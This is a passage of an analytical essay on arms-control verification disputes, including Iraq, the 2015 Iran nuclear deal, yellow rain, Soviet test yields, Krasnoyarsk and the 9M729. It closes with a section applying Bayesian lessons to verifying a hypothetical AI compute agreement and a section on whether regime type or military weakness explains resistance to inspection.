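Saddam's one-man rule explains Iraq's obstruction better than autocracy in general does. Autocracies can accept inspection. Soviet leaders had accepted intrusive inspection under one-party rule, and Saddam himself agreed in 1993 to long-term monitoring of important industrial sites. But in Iraq the same office guarded the ruler and hid the weapons, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without exposing how he was protected. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam's subordinates feared angering him even by making disclosures he had authorised.

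The American wish to overthrow Saddam probably mattered most, because it meant that what inspectors learned could be used against him. Gaddafi, whose rule was about as personal, opened his weapons sites when the United States was not demanding his removal. Saddam himself admitted inspectors to his palaces in 2002, once an invasion looked more dangerous than spying, so personal rule did not make access impossible.

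American politics also made a deal harder. Lee Feinstein, a State Department official at the time, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked any drastic loosening of sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that his strategy could work only if disarmament would credibly lead to sanctions relief, which American leaders could not offer. Democratic institutions in the United States had helped weaken Iraq's incentive to cooperate with inspections.

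### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iranians elect a president and a parliament, but an unelected council vets the candidates and a supreme leader has the final say. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement took effect in January 2016.

| Subject | Main limit or duty | Planned duration |
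|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | At most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Natanz, the main enrichment plant | 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | Monitoring of the key rotating parts | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all supplies | 25 years |

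The permitted stock contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, including 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount needed for one bomb. The American government estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months, which would give inspectors more time to notice an attempt.

The agreement covered the supply chain as well as the finished product. To enrich uranium undetected, Iran would have needed an unmonitored source of ore, a secret centrifuge workshop and a hidden plant. Instruments continuously measured uranium enrichment at the enrichment plants. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol.

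The IAEA could also ask to visit undeclared places, including military bases. Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to agree on access. If they did not agree, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide by majority vote, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, its three European partners and the European Union held five of the eight seats, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit.

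Until the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA repeatedly found in its quarterly reports that Iran was within its limits on enrichment, uranium stocks and centrifuges. Twice in 2016 Iran slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this both times. The IAEA said it was still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared nuclear material. Early in 2018 Israeli agents stole part of an Iranian archive. The documents showed that Iran had lied about its pre-2003 weapons work, but not that it was exceeding the 2015 limits.

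### Why the United States left

President Donald Trump's administration certified twice in 2017 that Iran was complying with the nuclear agreement. Trump withdrew from it anyway on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The next day the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was still implementing its nuclear commitments.

Critics objected mainly to what the agreement left out. It did not limit Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and sanctions relief could help pay for both. Its most important limits would also expire by 2031, after which Iran could legally build a large enrichment industry and be weeks away from a bomb. Even full compliance therefore did not reassure these critics, because Iran could wait out the limits and become more dangerous without violating them. Some critics also argued that 24 days was long enough to clean up a small weapons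 laboratory.

Defenders replied that the agreement was possible only because it was narrow, and that Iran's missiles would be more dangerous with nuclear warheads. Iran's promise in the NPT not to build a bomb had no expiry date, and traces of uranium usually remain detectable for much longer than 24 days. They also pointed out that withdrawal would remove the limits at once without replacing them.

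The critics were right about the agreement's scope, but later events support the defenders on the withdrawal. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021, almost ten years before the enrichment cap was to expire. Supporters of the withdrawal can answer that sanctions weakened Iran and that later air strikes destroyed plants the agreement would have let it keep. The strikes also left inspectors unable to account for the uranium enriched at those plants.

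Inspectors could not confirm that Iraq had complied, because it obstructed them and records were missing. In Iran, inspectors had verified that the country was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits, but an elected American president withdrew because he wanted different limits, so better monitoring would not have changed his mind.

Britain, France and Germany stayed in the agreement, so democracy alone cannot explain the American withdrawal. Competitive elections did make a reversal more likely, by bringing Donald Trump to power after he had campaigned against his predecessor's deal. Barack Obama had never submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave without a vote. Ratification might not have saved it, though, because Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

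### From lost monitoring to war

In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to restrict inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law, so even in an autocracy one part of the state could undermine a deal that another part had made. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. In June 2022 it removed 27 IAEA cameras, and the agency could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made.

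On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, partly over undeclared nuclear material from the years before the 2015 agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked. The agency still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

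The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That June the American and Iranian governments signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and the IAEA expected inspections to resume (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*). The two governments disagreed almost immediately about what Iran had promised. American officials said Iran would invite inspectors back, but a spokesman quoted by the Iranian state broadcaster denied any new commitment (Press TV, *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026).

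In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still had no access to the bombed sites, and that its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. It called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". The agency said it was ready to return at short notice, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, hoped to resume inspections very soon. The United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly told the board that no technical obstacle was keeping inspectors out, as reported in Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

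Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that much uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but the agency has been unable to do so since June 2025.

Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. These fears are understandable, since the United States and Israel have bombed Iran twice in less than nine months. But the safeguards agreement obliges Iran to account for its uranium, and a government planning to build a bomb would give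 the same reasons for keeping inspectors away.

The IAEA has suggested gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return. These steps could limit what inspections reveal about each site, but the agency cannot promise that nobody will bomb the sites afterwards.

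## Yellow rain, Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 missile: disputes over ambiguous evidence

Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where nobody has cheated. An alarm is then 16 times as likely if the state is cheating as if it is not. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. To apply it, an observer turns the prior into odds and multiplies:

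odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × 16

If an observer initially saw a 2 per cent chance of cheating, the alarm raises the odds from about 0.02 to about 0.33, a probability of about 25 per cent. For an observer who began at 20 per cent, it raises the odds from 0.25 to 4, or 80 per cent. If both want to be 90 per cent sure before they act, the first needs evidence with a total likelihood ratio of 441 and the second needs 36.

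Basing a prior partly on how a rival is ruled is reasonable if regime type predicts cheating, or predicts how likely outsiders are to hear about it. Suppose a free press would expose a secret programme within a year half the time, and a censored press only 5 per cent of the time. After a year without news, an observer who began at 20 per cent should drop to 11 per cent for the open country but only to 19 per cent for the closed one. (Dimona suggests that half is generous to the free press.)

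It is less reasonable to count a state's secrecy twice, first as grounds for a high prior and then as fresh evidence each time the state acts secretively. American analysts came close to doing this when they interpreted Iraq's obstruction of inspectors. General suspicion of a state also gives little support to any particular charge against it. The Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons programme that violated the 1972 convention, yet the best-known American accusation of Soviet toxin warfare was almost certainly wrong.

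### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reviews the evidence. Refugees from the Hmong, a highland people the CIA had recruited to fight in Laos, described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain. They and Cambodian soldiers handed over leaves and bark spotted with it. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins, in some samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims. American reports eventually listed about 400 attacks.

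In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. This should have weakened the charge that yellow rain was a weapon, but American officials treated the pollen as part of the weapon, saying it helped to keep the poison in victims' lungs. The analyst who had first suggested mycotoxins called it "a very clever, clever mixture".

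Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that even two spots on the same leaf contained different mixtures. A product from a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. The zoologist Thomas Seeley recognised the spots from their description as bee faeces. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee specialist watched wild honeybees drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high for people to see them easily. Chinese villagers had mistaken similar showers for poison in 1976.

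The laboratory evidence also weakened. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. The Minnesota laboratory had reported the toxins in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. But it had also reported them in 24 of 146 control subjects, or 16 per cent, according to a 1987 report by an American military intelligence analyst.

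Those figures cover different periods, but they imply a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4 for a single positive result, enough to raise an observer's confidence from 20 per cent to 38 per cent. Dozens of positive results would be much stronger evidence if their errors were independent, but contamination in one laboratory can affect many samples at once.

Supporters of the charge had some reasonable arguments. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, notes that the reported attacks matched independent intelligence on military operations surprisingly well. One American study found that trichothecenes could disappear from a leaf within a week, so the laboratories that tested later might have missed them. Britain, France and Canada publicly backed Washington, while Australia was openly sceptical. Tucker concluded that nobody had yet established whether toxin weapons had been used.

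Meselson and Robinson reply that no experiment has shown the toxins breaking down under the conditions in which the army and British laboratories stored their samples. A joint team from the State and Defense departments also began reinterviewing refugees in late 1983, and some of them withdrew or changed their accounts. The team investigated 36 suspected attacks in about seven months and found no medical evidence confirming any of them. Meselson was a leading critic of the charge from early on, so he is not a neutral judge. But the team and most of the laboratories that failed to confirm the charge worked for the American government or its allies, which makes their findings more persuasive.

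The yellow rain dispute never formally ended. Laos and Vietnam refused to admit United Nations investigators, who reported in December 1982 that they could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them. The American government did not publish its own team's negative conclusions, and outsiders learned of them from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration never withdrew the charge, and *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) points out that officials were still repeating it in 1987.

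### The size of Soviet nuclear tests

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had no seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, so it estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded elsewhere. After both countries began observing the limit in 1976, some American estimates were far above it.

The innocent explanation was geological. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs part of each wave. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger signal there. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) cites a 1965 American test in Alaska. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

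Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large Nevada explosions. With a correction b for the difference between the sites, it becomes:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − b) − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2. The table shows how much their calculated size depends on the correction.

| Correction (b) | Where it comes from | Calculated yield |
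|---|---|---|
| 0 | No correction | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Kazakhstan | 173 kilotons |
| 0.5 | The value that would give the legal limit | 150 kilotons |

In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half of what the data supported, because it did not want to miss a violation. That caution is defensible when deciding what to treat as suspicious, but the American government mistakenly treated the resulting suspicions as findings when it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 to 1990.

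The larger correction removed the apparent gross breaches but did not prove that every test was legal, because the biggest Soviet tests still averaged about 175 kilotons, above the limit of 150. Evernden and Marsh expected small seismological errors to explain the rest, and thought the Soviets would have gained no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that the remaining excesses were within the scatter expected if every test had been legal. The treaties also tolerated one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

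American institutions disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had violated limits on nuclear testing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact. Lawrence Livermore, which designs American nuclear weapons, had found no evidence of cheating, and its director repeated that conclusion to Congress in 1985. In 1986 the CIA adopted a new method that lowered its estimates of Soviet test yields, the New York Times reported (Gordon 1986).

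In June 1988 the head of the American arms control agency told Congress that violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This argument treats a wide margin of error as evidence of cheating. A measurement that is equally likely whether a country is complying or cheating has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the country is cheating.

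Better data could have settled much of the dispute. The two countries had agreed that, once they ratified the treaty, they would exchange yields from past tests so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's sites. The United States did not ratify it, so they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

That year each country also measured one of the other's explosions. An American cable system reportedly measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140. American officials announced that the test was legal and that the Soviets had no problem with it. They knew what yield their own engineers had planned, so they had good reason to doubt the cable reading. Soviet engineers presumably also knew the planned yields of their own tests, but American officials had no reason to trust what they said about them.

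In 1990 the administration softened the accusation to "past evidence suggested", and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country's territory and face outward. An inland radar may also help guide defensive missiles. In the 1980s the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files, the radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed north-east, across Soviet territory.

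Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. They also made countercharges. An internal Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, complains that the United States had put a new radar into service in Greenland, outside its own territory.

Prominent American supporters of arms control agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. Paul Warnke, who had led the country's arms control agency, said this to Congress, and Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, lists George Kennan and Robert McNamara among those who said it in print. They could agree because the rule covered where a radar stood and which way it faced. Anyone who accepted that this was an early-warning radar could see the breach without judging Soviet intentions.

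In July 1988 Colin Powell warned President Reagan, in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, that his advisers were split over whether to declare the radar a "material breach" of the treaty. Soviet officials had acknowledged internally in December 1986 that the radar broke the treaty. In August 1988 one of them privately told the head of the American arms control agency that it was in the wrong place, according to a message published by the U.S. State Department.

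Moscow offered to limit the Krasnoyarsk radar to space tracking, and at another point to let international staff run it. The United States insisted on complete destruction. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the argument had become largely a matter of "face".

In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told US Secretary of State James Baker that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar, built there for convenience and to save money. The following month he told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

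So American officials were right about the breach, but those who thought the radar was preparation for a nationwide missile defence were probably wrong. Shevardnadze had an interest in giving a more innocent explanation, though he had less reason to lie about the motive once he had admitted the violation. Even when a closed state has clearly cheated, its motive may be less threatening than other governments suspect.

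### Russia's 9M729 missile

From 2013 the United States privately complained to Russia about a new ground-launched cruise missile. It believed the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres, the range at which the INF Treaty's ban began. In its annual compliance reports from 2014 to 2018, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty. It did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

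Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the case in more detail in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base the missile on the ground. Coats said Russia first tested the 9M729 this way to well over 500 kilometres, then tested it from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this complexity partly explains why the Obama administration had not released a "smoking gun".

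Russia denied the charge and gave a briefing on the missile in January 2019. It said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and a senior general claimed that every relevant test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit. Russian Forces' *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) points out that this directly contradicted the American account, and argues that Washington should have said exactly where Russia was wrong. One of the two governments was making a false statement about past flights. Tracking data could have shown which one, but publishing it might have revealed how the United States collected it.

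The Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed the violation, which made the charge more credible to countries that could not see the American evidence. Russia replied that American launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could also fire offensive missiles (VOA). This was a legitimate concern, and access to the launchers could have helped to resolve it. Russia's complaint about the target missiles that the United States used to test its defences was weaker. According to Arms Control Wonk (2014), it was hard to reconcile with Russia's earlier acceptance of converted silos at an American base.

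In February 2019 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty in six months unless Russia returned to compliance. Russia suspended its own participation and refused to destroy the missiles, and the treaty ended that August. Better evidence may have emerged in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since late August (The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025)). Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it is not a neutral source, and the distance each missile flew matters more than the number of launches. A confirmed flight of well over 500 kilometres would show that Russia's stated range was false. On the evidence so far, the American charge was probably correct.

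Russia formally ended its moratorium on deploying such missiles in 2025. By then it was also complaining about newer American weapons, including one the United States tested beyond 499 kilometres in 2021, after the treaty ended (Arms Control Association, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

### Regime image, domestic politics and secret sources

The Soviet Union, a one-party state, was the accused in three of these disputes. The accusation was true of the Krasnoyarsk radar, almost certainly false of yellow rain and mostly false of the nuclear tests. Knowing how the country was ruled might have helped an official guess how often it cheated, but not which accusations were correct.

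How a state was ruled did affect how much evidence outsiders could get. Laos and Vietnam kept investigators out, and the Soviet Union published few of its nuclear test yields until 1989. But democracies also withheld data. In 1988 the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests and agreed that they could be published, but the American government refused to release them.

In *The politics of verification*, Gallagher (1999) studies test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on significant test limits. In her account, governments are divided internally as well as from each other, and must slowly build coalitions at home. The dispute over the yields of Soviet tests fits this account well. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan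 and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for the environmental group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, so he was not neutral either, but a former Pentagon official described much the same strategy in 1988.

Domestic politics can also change how much proof people demand. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, said in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 report on seismic verification that people who disagree about Soviet leaders' motives and the role of nuclear weapons will want different levels of verification. An observer with a 20 per cent prior needs a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach 50 per cent certainty and 396 to reach 99 per cent. Two people who agree on the prior and the data could therefore still disagree about whether to act.

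But hawks and doves did not always divide as this account predicts. President Carter's administration, which wanted a complete test ban, also protested about Soviet test yields and about chemical attacks in Laos. Livermore's weapons designers rejected the charge that the Soviets had cheated on nuclear tests, and doves accepted the charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar. People seem to have set aside political differences when the evidence was strong and they could check it for themselves.

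Governments can also face pressure to ignore violations. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* recalls a warning by David Kay, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, that governments may overlook evidence that would force them into difficult decisions. Washington's treatment of Israel's Dimona reactor is a clear example. A friendly regime can benefit from this reluctance even if everyone's prior is accurate.

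Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to reveal secret intelligence about a rival's violation but fear exposing how they got it. An international organisation can help if it can receive, analyse and act on the evidence without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson find that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But governments with good intelligence gain influence over the organisation, and everyone else has to trust a judgement they cannot check. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also sees risks on both sides but considers such sharing critical to effective verification.

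Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an agreement by showing that cheating is more common than people thought and by making the threat to other countries look greater. Governments that understand this publicise violations selectively, so a list of public accusations is a poor guide to which regimes cheat most.

Secrecy mattered most in the dispute over the 9M729, where the contested facts were in intelligence files. It explains less of the yellow rain dispute. American officials said they had compelling secret evidence, but the evidence they published did not support their accusation.

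None of the four disputes had a neutral body with both access to the evidence and the authority to rule on it. The United Nations team in the yellow rain case was independent but could not visit the sites. In the other three, the accuser and the accused each judged the evidence for themselves.

### An unexplained power draw

Suppose an AI agreement is in force, and a declared data centre uses more electricity than its reported jobs should need. Its operator may be hiding a training run, or the cooling system may be faulty. Or suppose the register lists 2,000 chips that inspectors cannot find. Someone may have moved them to a secret site, or scrapped them without completing the paperwork.

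If the monitor is as good as the one at the start of this section, the two observers will put the chance of a violation at 25 and 80 per cent after an alarm. Checking 200 honest data centres once a month would produce about ten false alarms each time.

Now suppose the agreement allows inspectors to visit and count the chips. They can account for all of them at 90 per cent of honest sites, but at only 5 per cent of cheating ones. The table shows what the two observers should then believe.

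| | Prior of 2 per cent | Prior of 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| After the alarm | 25 per cent | 80 per cent |
| If the visit accounts for the chips | 2 per cent | 18 per cent |
| If it does not | 76 per cent | 97 per cent |

The visit brings both observers much closer to the truth, though it doesn't remove the difference between them. They might have disagreed beforehand about whether to stay in the agreement, but they would probably make the same choice after the visit.

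The argument over Soviet tests suggests doing the calibration first. Each side could run known jobs on a known number of chips while the other records the power they use. If that reduced false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would rise from 16 to 160, and a single alarm would raise the two observers' estimates of the probability of a violation to 77 and 98 per cent. Improving detection from 80 to 100 per cent instead would raise the ratio only to 20. Calibration would reveal something about how efficiently each side uses its chips, but the benefit seems to justify that disclosure. The parties should calibrate before the agreement takes effect, without waiting for ratification.

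Yellow rain shows the risk of relying on one laboratory. If inspectors check a declared job by re-running parts of it, two teams should do so separately, and their samples should include some already known to be honest or false. The Clinton administration did not apply this lesson in 1998, when it bombed a Sudanese medicine factory. Tucker notes that its public evidence of chemical weapons there was a single soil sample, which no neutral laboratory had confirmed.

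How easily a violation can be judged also depends on how the rule is worded. Krasnoyarsk became easier to judge because the treaty specified where such a radar could be built and which way it had to face. A rule that every registered chip must be at its declared address has the same advantage, since nobody has to prove what a missing chip was used for. A ban on training for "military purposes" would leave much more room for suspicion.

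An article in War on the Rocks proposes a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the parties, that would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for controlled access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Tucker's distinction between two standards of proof would suit this arrangement. Evidence that makes a violation more likely than not could justify publicly expressing concern or demanding an inspection, while penalties would require proof closer to the standard of a criminal trial.

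An AI agreement could set an even lower threshold for a visit. Any unexplained gap above an agreed size could trigger one automatically, without anyone first estimating the chance of cheating. The agreement could also make refusing a visit a breach in itself, so governments would not have to guess, as they did with Iraq, whether a state was hiding weapons or protecting its ruler. That would work only if inspectors could protect unrelated secrets.

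These rules would help most at declared sites. Evidence of an undeclared site would usually come from a rival's intelligence agency, which might want to keep its sources secret and could have reasons to exaggerate. The secretariat would need to accept such evidence in confidence and look for independent confirmation, perhaps from a third country with its own intelligence, as the Netherlands had on the 9M729.

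## Regime type or military weakness: who resists transparency

A militarily weak autocracy that refuses inspectors may be protecting its political system or hiding its weakness, so weak democracies and strong autocracies make better tests. If regime type determines who resists inspection, weak democracies should admit inspectors and strong autocracies should refuse them. If military weakness determines it, the reverse should happen. A strong democracy that refused inspectors would be evidence against both explanations.

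### Britain between the wars

Britain in the early 1930s was a secure democracy with neglected armed forces. The great powers had agreed to limit large warships, but years of talks about armies and air forces produced no agreement. Coe and Vaynman use British cabinet papers to explain the difference. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Any limit on armies or air forces would have required them, because conscription gave a country trained reserves that it could call up quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers.

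British officials did not want arms inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned that inspectors might find out how much war material Britain had in store. Some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

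Britain wanted to hide its military weakness even from France, another democracy. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack. If French inspectors saw how small a force Britain could send, the promise would be worth much less.

France wanted inspections because nothing else could assure it that Germany was still the weaker power. Britain also thought inspection was necessary for the German army, though not for its own. The United States did not want inspections, partly because Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. These three democracies took different positions, and each position suited the country's military situation.

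Germany was a democracy for most of the time it was under Allied supervision after its defeat in 1918, but its army still secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Britain and France both judged that the supervision had worked.

The British papers are good evidence because officials wrote them for each other rather than the public. They may exaggerate a little, since a navy that wants more money has a reason to stress its shortages. The Admiralty also worried that inspectors would discover its defence preparations, which a well-supplied navy would also have wanted to hide.

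### American refusals from a position of strength

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and in the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. The 2001 draft would have required each state to declare its biodefence laboratories and certain other sites, accept occasional visits, and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told negotiators in Geneva that the United States would not accept the draft even if others amended it. He said the protocol would put national security and commercial secrets at risk without doing much to expose cheating.

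Military weakness cannot explain why the United States rejected the verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, because the country had no military equal at the time. That September the New York Times reported that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists could do it. Officials told the newspaper that the work was defensive, and that keeping such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. A visiting inspector could easily have mistaken either project for part of a weapons programme.

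The American objection had some merit. Biotechnology is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, and a laboratory can clean up before inspectors arrive. Inspections might therefore have exposed a lot of legitimate work while missing a careful violator. But Britain and other European democracies, which also had drug companies and biodefence laboratories, supported the protocol. China, Iran and several other autocracies also had objections, but because the United States rejected the draft, they never had to decide whether to accept a final version.

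American policy on chemical weapons was more mixed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site on another member's territory. The host may cover unrelated equipment but has no right to refuse the inspection. However, the 1998 US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

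No president is known to have used this power, and international inspectors monitored the destruction of the American chemical arsenal until the work finished in 2023. The law still does some harm, because it gives other members a precedent for claiming the same exception.

Democratic institutions can make this kind of resistance more likely. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, so a minority can demand conditions or block it. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to find which combinations of conditions accompanied support or opposition. It concludes that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of American arms control after the Cold War. Twenty-four decisions by one country are weak evidence about democracies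 in general. The executive was an obstacle too, backing away from "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections in 1987.

### China's case for secrecy

China's government has argued for decades that openness about nuclear forces favours the stronger side. It says a country should be open about its intentions, as China claims to be by promising never to use nuclear weapons first. It also says the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts before they ask smaller powers to reveal the numbers and locations of their weapons.

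This argument is sound for a small arsenal. In the 1990s China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. Suppose an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of the missiles it has located. If it has located ten of 20 missiles, it destroys nine and 11 survive. If inspections help it locate 95 per cent, only about three survive, which may be too few to deter an attack. With the same inspections, a force of 400 missiles would still have 58 left after the attack.

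China's arsenal has since grown quickly. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. The American stockpile stayed at around 3,700, so the American advantage shrank from about 18:1 to about 6:1. China's arsenal has also become somewhat less secret. In 2021, independent researchers using commercial satellite images found fields of about 300 new missile silos in northern and western China.

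China's position has changed much less than its arsenal. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who headed the foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. In August 2025 the ministry called joining such talks neither reasonable nor realistic, again because China's forces were much smaller. China and the United States did hold a round of nuclear talks in November 2023, but China suspended further talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

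If weakness fully explained China's secrecy, its resistance to transparency should have softened as the military gap narrowed. It has not yet, which is some evidence against that explanation. But the gap is still large, and a country that is building up its forces has a reason to hide its plans until it has finished. Soviet leaders also kept inspectors out for more than a decade after reaching rough nuclear parity.

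Britain and France have both published upper limits on their arsenals, although each has fewer warheads than China, which has never published a figure. This is one of the better pieces of evidence that regime type matters, since the democracies are more open despite being the weaker nuclear powers. But they are also American allies, and they keep most of their warheads for submarines, which are hard to find at sea even if everyone knows how many warheads they carry. A published total is also much less intrusive than an inspection.

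China accepts inspectors where they cannot see its nuclear forces, as it does as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chatham House (2026) suggests that nuclear powers not ready to negotiate a binding treaty may still agree to smaller steps. The report counts confidence-building measures and technical exchanges as arms control, which would give China more options than full inspection or none.

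### What United Nations votes suggest

Individual cases can mislead, so we should check whether the same patterns appear across many countries. Tobias Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, measures governments' support for arms control by their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. He read 1,178 arms control resolutions adopted since the Cold War and judged whether each one strengthened or weakened arms control, and whether governments might have voted on it for some other reason. He then gave each country's vote a value that reflects its support.

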